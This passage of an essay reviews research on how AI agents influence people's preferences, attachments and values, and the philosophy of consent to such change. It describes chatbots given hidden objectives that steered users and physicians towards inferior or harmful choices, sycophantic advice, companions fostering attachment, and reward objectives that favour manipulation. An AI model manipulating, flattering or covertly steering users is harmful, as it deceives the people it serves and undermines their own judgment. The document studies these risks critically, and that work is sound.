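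The effects could be larger or smaller on other topics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views, such as abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations. Everyday money and work came up in 4.5%, and an agent that plans meals or holidays has a chance to influence people's choices every time they use it. Many people have no settled view on which pension or care home to choose, which should make them easier to influence than voters.

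Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might keep an agent. The effects faded in every follow-up, which suggests that opinions drift back once the pressure stops, but an agent that kept up the pressure could prevent that. No one knows whether influence builds up, levels off or provokes resistance over several years.

The chatbot could only talk, and its effect was small partly because it had few openings. That would hardly limit an agent that books the hotel or orders the food. The petition results suggest that planning and convenience can change people's actions even when arguments don't change their opinions.

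The effect of personal targeting is harder to judge. The Science study found that it added less than half a point, but the models had at most a person's starting opinion, the reasons they gave for it and nine facts such as age and party. A year of someone's emails could show an agent whom they trust and which arguments they have already rejected. Nobody has tested whether that would make a large difference. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot could use information about its users but wasn't instructed to tailor its arguments or timing to them.

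A determined company could also go further than Velez and colleagues and train a model to persuade, as the Science study did, instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions. Velez's participants also knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more careful. But the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have had.

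### A trial that could settle the dispute

Sceptics and worried researchers mostly agree about the existing results but disagree about what would happen if an agent acted for someone over a long period. A year-long trial like the one suggested for cultural drift could test this, if it also compared the effects of presenting arguments and of arranging the options.

Suppose several thousand volunteers used a personal agent for their travel for a year. One group would have an ordinary agent. A second would have an agent that argued for trains or for planes whenever a trip came up, but listed and booked the options neutrally. A third would have an agent that never argued, but listed trains or planes first and chose them by default. A fourth would have an agent that used both methods. Chance would decide whether each biased agent favoured trains or planes, so that a real advantage of one over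 the other could not explain the results. Only half of the biased agents would be allowed to use everything they knew about the person.

After the year, everyone would switch to the same neutral agent. The researchers would then track their bookings for six months and ask them, without an agent's help, how they would choose between journeys of equal price and length. If people whose agents had favoured trains went straight back to flying, the agent had controlled their behaviour without changing what they wanted. If they kept taking trains, the researchers could ask whether the lasting change came from a new taste, a new belief about trains or habit.

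The trial would have to be large. Velez and colleagues had measured people's opinions several times beforehand, which made 2,566 people just enough to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Precision improves with the square root of the number of people, so detecting an effect half as large equally well would take about four times as many, or roughly 10,000. Comparing several kinds of agent would take more. An AI company could run such a trial much more easily than a university, though outsiders would have reason to want independent researchers in charge.

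The trial would also need the volunteers' consent. They could agree in advance to use an agent that might be biased about something, without knowing what, and learn the details at the end. The warning would make some of them more watchful than ordinary users, so the trial would probably understate the effect.

If arguing and arranging both had almost no effect, the sceptics' case would extend well beyond politics. If arguing did little but arranging caused a lasting change, experiments on conversation would have been measuring the weaker form of influence. Travel is a minor subject, and a trial of this kind would not test attachment to the agent, which the institute's four-week study addresses, or whether people can spot an adviser with a hidden objective, which another trial has tested.

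## Whether people notice, and whether their attachments and values change

People often fail to notice that an AI adviser is steering them, even on subjects they know well. They can also grow more attached to a chatbot over a month while liking it less. Researchers know much less about whether values change, and no published study seems to have measured people's values before and after months of using an AI agent.

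### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which some people took advice from a chatbot that was secretly working against them. PNAS published a revised version in September 2026. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some had decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others had emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse responses to an emotional problem included avoiding it and blaming oneself.

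Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The chatbot had a profile of their personality. One version tried to help. Another had a hidden objective. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points if the participant ended up favouring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and 0 for the best one. A third version had the same objective plus a set of manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt.

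The hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post on the published version. For example, if 20% of people would have preferred an inferior option anyway, multiplying the odds by five would raise that to about 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for decisions about money and 20 for emotional problems.

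Most people still called the chatbot helpful. The researchers didn't ask whether it had other motives, but some participants raised the possibility themselves. The preprint gives these figures:

| Chatbot | Helpful (money) | Suspected (money) | Helpful (emotional) | Suspected (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 13.2% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
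| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The tactics didn't reliably make the chatbot more persuasive, which suggests that a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to steer its users. But for decisions about money, more people became suspicious of the chatbot when it used the tactics. This fits the sceptics' view that people notice heavy-handed steering, though each group had only about 40 people, so the 13.2% who became suspicious amounts to about five.

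These figures probably overstate how many people noticed nothing. Someone can find a chatbot helpful and still have doubts about it, and people who had doubts may not have mentioned them.

The neutral chatbot improved many people's decisions. In about 30% of cases, they switched to the best option after talking to it. Listening to a well-informed adviser makes sense if the adviser is honest, but the participants had no easy way to check whether their chatbot was.

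The decisions were also hypothetical, and many of the changes were probably in people's beliefs rather than their values. Someone who picks a bad fitness tracker because a chatbot misdescribed it still wants a good one. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that people can miss an adviser's hidden objective than that such an adviser changes their values.

### Doctors steered towards harmful decisions

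In a larger experiment, expertise did little to protect doctors from being steered by AI. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians from 42 countries work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all knew. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of hidden instructions, one telling it to steer them towards the correct decision and the other towards a harmful one. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which decisions were correct and which were harmful.

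Physicians made the harmful decision 2% of the time with the helpful instructions and 49% of the time with the adversarial ones. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 presumably noticed something odd but still made harmful decisions. Only two physicians suspected that the AI was steering or manipulating them.

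This is stronger evidence than the fitness tracker trial, because the participants were experts and the harmful decisions were clearly wrong by their own profession's standards. But the physicians were treating cases on a screen, without colleagues to consult or a patient whose condition would get worse. The result also doesn't show that their values changed, since they presumably wanted to help the patient throughout.

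### Experts who followed a coin flip

Many decisions have no correct answer, and in those cases an adviser can steer someone without saying anything false. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members.

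The analysis involved four choices between defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

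Across the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

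The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Its assigned preference for that decision moved people by 17 points, which could have been chance. But the four earlier coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly by influencing the method. The result for the earlier coin flips is more tentative because it wasn't part of the researchers' registered analysis plan. Cornelißen points out that they also registered that plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

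Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their choices. Over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

That 15% is easy to overinterpret. People asked to justify a method usually give a reason for it rather than say who suggested it. The analysts knew they were working with an agent and could read its arguments, but they could not have known that a coin flip had decided which side it argued. Many of them may have found the arguments convincing, in which case the agent persuaded them openly, except that it concealed why it had picked that side.

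Following the agent also had advantages. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. With AI, the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst with no strong view on how to measure a harvest loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion.

It would matter more if the choice depended on what the person cares about. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. Two financial advisers might reasonably disagree about how much risk a 60-year-old should take with her pension. If she adopts her agent's default view as her own, that default has replaced her attitude to risk in that decision.

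The analysts' sense of ownership also matters to how preferences form. Sharot and colleagues found that people grow fonder of an option only if they believe they chose it. People could therefore grow fonder of an option that an agent largely chose for them, as long as they regard the decision as their own. Researchers could test this by giving the same analysts a new dataset some months later, without an agent, and seeing which methods they use.

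Expertise may still help with some kinds of mistake. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. Checking helps find invalid solutions, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent had consistently favoured one valid solution over another.

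### When people know about the bias

Much of the concern about hidden influence assumes that people would resist it if they knew. Two experiments suggest that they often don't.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot promoting the worse fund was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had a smaller effect.

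The other experiment used a writing tool that suggested how to finish people's sentences. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. When the suggestions favored one side, people's opinions afterwards leaned the same way. They weren't aware of the effect, and it persisted even when researchers told them about the bias, whether before or after they wrote.

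People can know that an adviser has an interest in what they choose and still not know which of its statements to discount. A customer who learns that a bank earns more from one fund still has to judge the fund, and the bank's chatbot may be her only source of information. A writer who knows that her software is biased may still accept a suggestion because it fits her sentence.

Advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how to donate real money after talking to an AI, talking to a person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Donations did go up in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI was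 trying to raise money. An AI may need an aim, whether from its instructions or from training, before people's trust in it shifts their choices in the same direction.

### Liking and attachment

In a four-week study of about 2,000 adults by the UK AI Security Institute, people came to enjoy a chatbot less but grew more attached to it and sought more of its company. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, compares this pattern to addiction.

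The models varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and users became most attached to those that did so moderately. A developer that screens for dangerous products by testing only for chatbots that declare their love or beg the user to stay might therefore miss the ones that create the strongest attachment.

This finding makes the choice of reward important. If a company trained a companion on users' ratings, its score would fall as users enjoyed it less, and training would push the model to be more enjoyable. If the company trained it on how often people came back, as Han and colleagues want to explore, the same users would count as a success even though they enjoyed it less.

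Some psychologists question whether people's bonds with robots and chatbots should be called "attachment". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of these bonds. The reviewers accept that the bonds can be personally meaningful, but conclude that the studies don't establish attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement varies widely. In psychology, attachment usually includes turning to someone for comfort when distressed and being distressed when separated from them, as well as wanting contact.

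The dispute over terms doesn't undermine the institute's main result. If people want a chatbot's company more after a month than they did at the start, some of their preferences have changed. But this doesn't mean that their values have changed. A woman might talk to her assistant every evening and still care most about her friends. If she started declining their invitations, and later came to think that friendship was overrated, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in her values. Four weeks is too short to see whether this happens.

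### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy could affect people's relationships more directly. In a 2025 paper on social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

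The last finding helps explain why sycophancy persists, although users' preferences are only one of its causes. People can like an adviser more for giving them worse advice, so developers can't rely on users' ratings to detect the problem.

A chatbot also gets only one side of a quarrel. IBTimes UK's *She Trusted ChatGPT's Take on Him Over Her Friends* (2026) warns that chatbots tend to affirm one-sided accounts, which may leave people too certain. Memory could make this worse. Suppose Alice complains about her sister after an argument, and her assistant stores the note "sister is controlling". The next time the sisters argue, the assistant will start from that note, and Alice may also start out thinking of her sister as controlling.

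The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships ended. People can also refuse to apologise without their values having changed. Alice might care about her sister as much as ever but believe she did nothing wrong. Still, if an assistant took her side in every argument for several years, she could lose the habit of making up and eventually care less about doing so. Changes in beliefs could plausibly lead to changes in values this way, but nobody has tracked people over time to see whether they do.

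### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs that people were losing touch with their own values. An automated tool rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude while keeping users' identities and messages private. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

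They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure her, without her realising, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks. In the second case she has the facts right, but her judgment about what matters has changed.

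A transcript can't usually reveal whether any of this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured its potential:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, as when the AI confirms a user's story of persecution.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI, as when it declares a partner "toxic" and the user doesn't work out what she herself thinks.
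- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over actions that depend on her values, as when the AI writes all her messages to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making harm more likely. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even a low rate can affect many people. If a service had 50 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 25,000 such conversations a day.

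Some examples show how far people can go in handing decisions to an AI. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The AI supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. In another, users called the AI "Master" or a similar title and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

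Users seemed to like these conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. They note that this may be a weakness of training on short-term approval, but it may also reflect a real wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

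Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters, so the increase can't be attributed to any particular model.

The study found some harm that had already happened. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed and acted on them. Others regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". That remark suggests the user's values were intact, since she could still recognise that the message didn't express them.

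The researchers found no such cases for value judgments. They don't treat this as evidence that users' values never change, because a conversation often doesn't reveal those values. Such changes are also hard to find in transcripts because the user may not regret them. She can say that she regrets a message, but she judges a change in her values by her new values.

The category for value judgments is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers people who defer to the AI on a moral judgment. A man who asks the AI whether his brother was wrong, and accepts its answer, may still care about loyalty and fairness as much as he did before.

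### What would turn a choice into a value

These studies measured choices, deference, attachment and intentions. A change in values would have to last and affect situations the agent had nothing to do with, because values are standards people apply generally. No one has measured that, so any claim that AI agents change people's values is an inference from shorter and narrower effects.

One way to make the inference is to assume that small effects build up. Suppose an agent moves someone's view by 1 point every week, and the effect of each push fades steadily, with 40% left after a month. That is close to what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for single conversations. About 80% of the effect then survives each week, and the total after many weeks approaches

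1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 points

On these assumptions, the agent would never move the person more than about 5 points, and years of pressure would have little more effect than a few months. If the agent stopped, less than a third of a point would remain after about three months.

But the effects of persuasion may not fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect remained after each month, only about 1% would be left after five months. In the comparison with human experts, about 15% of the AI's effect was left after five to ten months. The two studies used different topics and methods, and not everyone replied to the follow-up. Still, if part of each effect lasts, repeated attempts at persuasion could add up to more than 5 points.

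The eight-week field experiment on basic income found no clear sign of such a build-up, but its chatbot had few chances to repeat itself.

Fading also matters less if a change leads to circumstances that sustain it. If Joel's agent disappeared tomorrow, his friends in the cycling group would still expect him on Saturday. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about harmful changes, that people who act on distorted beliefs or borrowed values end up in circumstances that reflect them, and may take a long time to realise it. Such circumstances seem more likely than argument to make a change last, and short experiments on conversation can't detect their effect.

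The evidence that long-term partners hardly change each other's politics is somewhat reassuring. But politics is only one part of what people value, and a partner doesn't usually manage someone's whole calendar, whereas an AI agent might.

### How to measure a change in values

The trial of travel agents described earlier would test whether an agent can change people's preference for trains or planes. Testing for a change in values would require measuring people on matters the agent doesn't handle.

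Suppose volunteers used an agent for a year to plan their work and time. For half of them, the agent would slightly favour achievement whenever two plans were equally reasonable, for example by suggesting a course on a free evening. For the other half, it would slightly favour time with family and friends. A third group would have no agent, to show how people's values change without one.

The researchers would measure everyone's values several times before the year began, because people answer the same questions differently from one week to the next. A standard questionnaire would be weak evidence on its own, since participants might just repeat phrases they had picked up from the agent. The researchers would also need to observe real choices that the agent had no part in, such as whether a participant takes a cash bonus or a paid day off with someone they love. Friends and relatives who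 didn't know which agent a participant had could report whether the participant's priorities seemed different.

After a year the researchers would switch off the agents, and six months later they would repeat the measurements. If a difference appeared only in the participants' calendars, the participants would have been deferring to the agent. If it also appeared in unrelated choices but vanished within six months, the agent would have had a broad but temporary influence. If it was still there after six months, the participants' values would probably have changed.

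The same trial could test whether people notice these changes. Before seeing their original answers, participants would try to remember them and say what had changed and why. A participant might now value achievement much more but be sure she always had, or she might notice the change but wrongly attribute it to getting older. Comparing the groups would show how much the agents had contributed on average, though it could not prove what had changed any one person.

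The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. For a four in five chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common approximation is

people per group ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. If r is 0.8, detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 580 people in each group, or roughly 1,700 across three groups. Many people would drop out over 18 months, so the researchers would need to recruit more.

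The main obstacle is probably ethical, because the trial would try to change what people care about. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking volunteers beforehand whether they would be content with a change in either direction, and excluding anyone who wouldn't.

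## Which preferences count, and what consent to changing them would require

Even a perfect measurement of how an agent had changed someone wouldn't show whether it had wronged her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second version of Alice's story, in which the developer has trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who first asked for help would be horrified by this outcome and call it manipulation.

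Later Alice would say that the assistant served her well, and earlier Alice would say that it betrayed her. Later Alice has to live with the result, but earlier Alice formed her view before the assistant had any influence on it.

### Past and future desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether a desire still counts once the person has lost it. Suppose that for fifty years a man's two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he help save it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If a desire's strength and duration matter but not when he has it, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he will want in his few remaining years. He would then have to keep paying, although he doesn't want to and never will again. Parfit notes that this conclusion may embarrass anyone who gives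 equal weight to all of a person's desires, past, present and future.

Some desires apply only while they last. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. Alice's request was different, because she told the assistant to refuse whatever she asked for later.

Parfit finds it plausible that people can ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind about what is worth wanting, except in the minority of cases where they regard the change of mind as a corruption. But the same reasoning applies to desires that someone doesn't have yet. He cites Thomas Nagel's example of a man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. The man could dismiss those future values as worthless, or treat both sets as preferences that deserve some weight.

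So neither Alice's earlier view nor her later one takes priority just because of when she held it. Most people would accept her later view if she had read new medical research and concluded that her worries were groundless. They would be more likely to call the change a corruption if the assistant had lulled her into it. Her final opinion could be the same in both cases, so people would be judging how she reached it.

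### Changes that nobody can evaluate beforehand

The assistant could ask Alice's permission before changing her, but she may not be able to judge what she is agreeing to. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. Every vampire she meets recommends it, including an old friend. But she can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one, and the bite itself may be why vampires recommend it.

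Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and permanently changes what they care about. Having a child, joining the army and emigrating can all be transformative. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out the argument that you can't estimate the value of such an experience in advance. You can know what the experience is like only by having it, and you can estimate its value to you only if you know what it is like. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, cites several philosophers who reject the first premise because they think people can imagine such experiences.

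Even if Paul is right, people choose to become parents, and we still treat their choice as valid although they couldn't fully imagine the result. So consent can't require knowing what a change will feel like, though it can require knowing what kind of change to expect. Most changes a personal agent causes will also be much smaller than becoming a parent. But prospective parents usually know they have a decision to make, whereas Joel became a cyclist through months of Thursday suggestions without ever deciding to.

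### Asking before and after

Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, which means presenting a choice so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. But Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that this criterion may give no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice.

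Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, objects that approval can be a product of the nudge. If a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting, he may come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. Asking him both before and after would solve this case, since he would have said no beforehand. But Pettigrew describes another man who would say yes both times, although the nudge makes his life worse. The numbers show how much each man values each life:

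| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Unhappy Parent always prefers being a parent to not being one. But he will value his life at 12 if he adopts, and will still value it at 120 if he doesn't.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group, so it should use a weighted average of their values. Suppose it gives itself three-quarters of the weight and its future self one quarter. For Happy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying childless is worth 12. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying childless is worth 120. Pettigrew's revised test, which uses these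 averages both before and after the nudge, therefore allows the government to nudge the man who doesn't want a child but not the man who does.

How much weight people give their past and future selves is partly up to them. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew explains that people owe some weight to their future selves, whom their decisions affect, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for them. If Alice had kept to a difficult diet for two years, her earlier self would have a stronger claim.

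An agent could exploit this method by making people extremely fond of whatever it provides. Happy Parent's later enthusiasm is so great that adopting scores higher if his future self gets any weight above one thirtieth. With Pettigrew's weights, showing Bob conspiracy content scores −50 and leaving him alone scores 10, so the test rules out showing it. But if the content made Bob rate it above 340 instead of 100, showing it to him would pass. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self they find alien, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. Natural Bob could use this to block the change, but only if he foresaw it.

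Many people who consult an agent have no settled preferences. Someone choosing her first pension may never have thought about how much her retired self matters to her. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such a person toward a preference if it has strong evidence that she would have reached it herself by thinking about the question. If she has no such underlying preference, he thinks the nudge is wrong, because it would let the government decide what its citizens want. He suggests that this objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life, which could include a company whose agent advises millions of people.

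### Manipulation and legitimate change

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it does. In Jones and Bergen's summary of their account, someone persuaded by an open argument understands why her beliefs changed and can endorse the result, while someone who discovers she has been manipulated feels "played" and can't understand her own motives. Benn and Lazar don't require manipulation to be hidden. Like Ashton and Franklin, they think someone can know about an attempt to manipulate her, and even how it works, and still fall for it.

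A companion app that begs a lonely user not to log off hides nothing, but many people would call it manipulative. Benn and Lazar's view also fits the experiment with index funds, where disclosing the bank's interest made no difference. If manipulation had to be hidden, a short notice might make the chatbot's influence acceptable without weakening it. A defender of Susser and colleagues could reply that the notice revealed the bank's motive but not how the chatbot influenced people, so part of the influence stayed hidden.

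People also have preferences about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. These differ from a wish to have particular tastes. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. An agent that planned his meals could suggest mild recipes or secretly add mushrooms to his food. Either might give him the taste he wants, but he might agree only to the first.

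Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so Alice's wish to be healthy doesn't make her cravings irrelevant. They also question the common idea that a person's real interests are whatever she would want after calm, fully informed reflection. Some people feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments, and Alice might feel most like herself when sharing a pizza with friends.

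Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Her standard doesn't rest only on what the person prefers. In her view, legitimacy depends on how values change rather than on which values result, and especially on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

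Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Only his change is legitimate, although they end up with the same taste. A third person has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them many jazz videos and they become obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to change, and the company's commercial interests helped determine what they saw. Many of the changes that personal agents cause will probably be ambiguous in the same way.

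### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Anyone who trains an agent on people's ratings has to decide, at least implicitly, which version of a person's ratings to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, using their model in which a person's ratings can change:

| Objective | What the agent tries to increase | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings the person gives at each moment | Converts Bob if it runs for long enough |
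| Final reward | Ratings of the whole period by the person at the end | Ignores everything the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | Ratings by the person at the start | Can lock people in, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the person as they would have become without the agent | Can't aim to improve on that path, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ratings at each moment, provided that the person changes exactly as they would have without the agent | Often leaves almost nothing the agent may do |
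| Myopic reward | The rating of the next action only | Still rewards clickbait, and gives up long-term planning |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Benefits that no version of the person would think worse than having no agent | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it gives an agent more reason to influence people than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, getting Bob to like conspiracy content increases the agent's total reward only after several days. Under final reward, it does so on the first day, because Bob rates the content after it has influenced him and gives it 100 points instead of −100. Carroll and colleagues think standard training from human feedback resembles final reward, because people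 judge an answer after reading it.

Under natural shifts reward, the agent judges its actions by the preferences Alice would have developed without it, rather than the ones it gave her. But she asked for help because she didn't like where she was heading. If she would have ended up eating fast food every day, the agent would judge its actions by the tastes she would have had then. Constrained real-time reward is stricter, and would forbid the agent to coach her at all if coaching changed her tastes.

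Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") to allow influence that is clearly good. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that could come to exist thinks it at least as good as having the agent do nothing. The agent must then choose a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. It could renew Alice's prescription if every possible Alice would be glad of it, but it couldn't coach her if one possible Alice preferred burgers and would rather have no coach. Every item of conspiracy content makes natural Bob worse off, so Bob's agent has to do nothing. Diana's trainer also has to do nothing, because her ratings have the same structure as Bob's.

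The failure of these eight objectives doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that designers will probably have to choose between agents that are safe but add little and agents whose designers have decided which influences are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do so.

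The paper's model can record that Bob dislikes conspiracy content, but it can't directly record that he objects to how he came to like it. The paper suggests letting people rate the changes to their preferences. Ammann's account and the idea of preference-change preferences both imply that this information matters, and asking for consent is one way to get it.

### Four conditions for consent

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should ask people whether they are comfortable with a change in their preferences before showing them anything that would cause it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid the reactions it might produce. Together with the work on transformative experience, nudging and legitimate change, their proposal suggests four conditions for consent to an agent's influence:

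- The person knows what kind of change to expect, even if she can't know what it will feel like.
- She can refuse it without losing something she needs.
- She can stop the process and, as far as possible, reverse the change.
- She agrees to the method as well as the result.

We don't usually expect a friend to meet these conditions before recommending a book, but they are more reasonable for a company that influences many people at once, knows much more about them than they know about it, and may profit from what they come to want. The conditions should also be stricter for bigger changes. Someone might not mind if an agent changed her favourite pasta, but mind a great deal if it made her fonder of gambling.

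### A coach, a companion and a shopping agent

Alice's original request to her health coach meets most of the conditions. She knows she may lose some of her taste for fast food, and she asked for the change herself. She might agree to meal plans and reminders but refuse frightening messages about heart attacks. The soothing assistant in the second version of the story does not meet them, because Alice expected help eating better and never agreed to let it talk her out of her worries.

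Alice asked the coach to refuse her future requests. If it followed that instruction forever, she could not reverse the change, but if it gave in to her first craving, it would be useless. She could agree in advance to a delay. If she asked for a burger on Friday night, the coach would refuse, but she could cancel the whole arrangement on Saturday morning. Her earlier decision could then override a passing craving without stopping her from changing her mind after some thought.

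Consent to an AI companion is harder to judge. A widower called Tom might sign up for one because his evenings are lonely. The developer could warn him that he may grow more attached to it while enjoying it less, and he could easily refuse then. After six months, leaving might feel like another bereavement, so his freedom to stop would protect him much less. His consent on the first day therefore can't cover the whole relationship.

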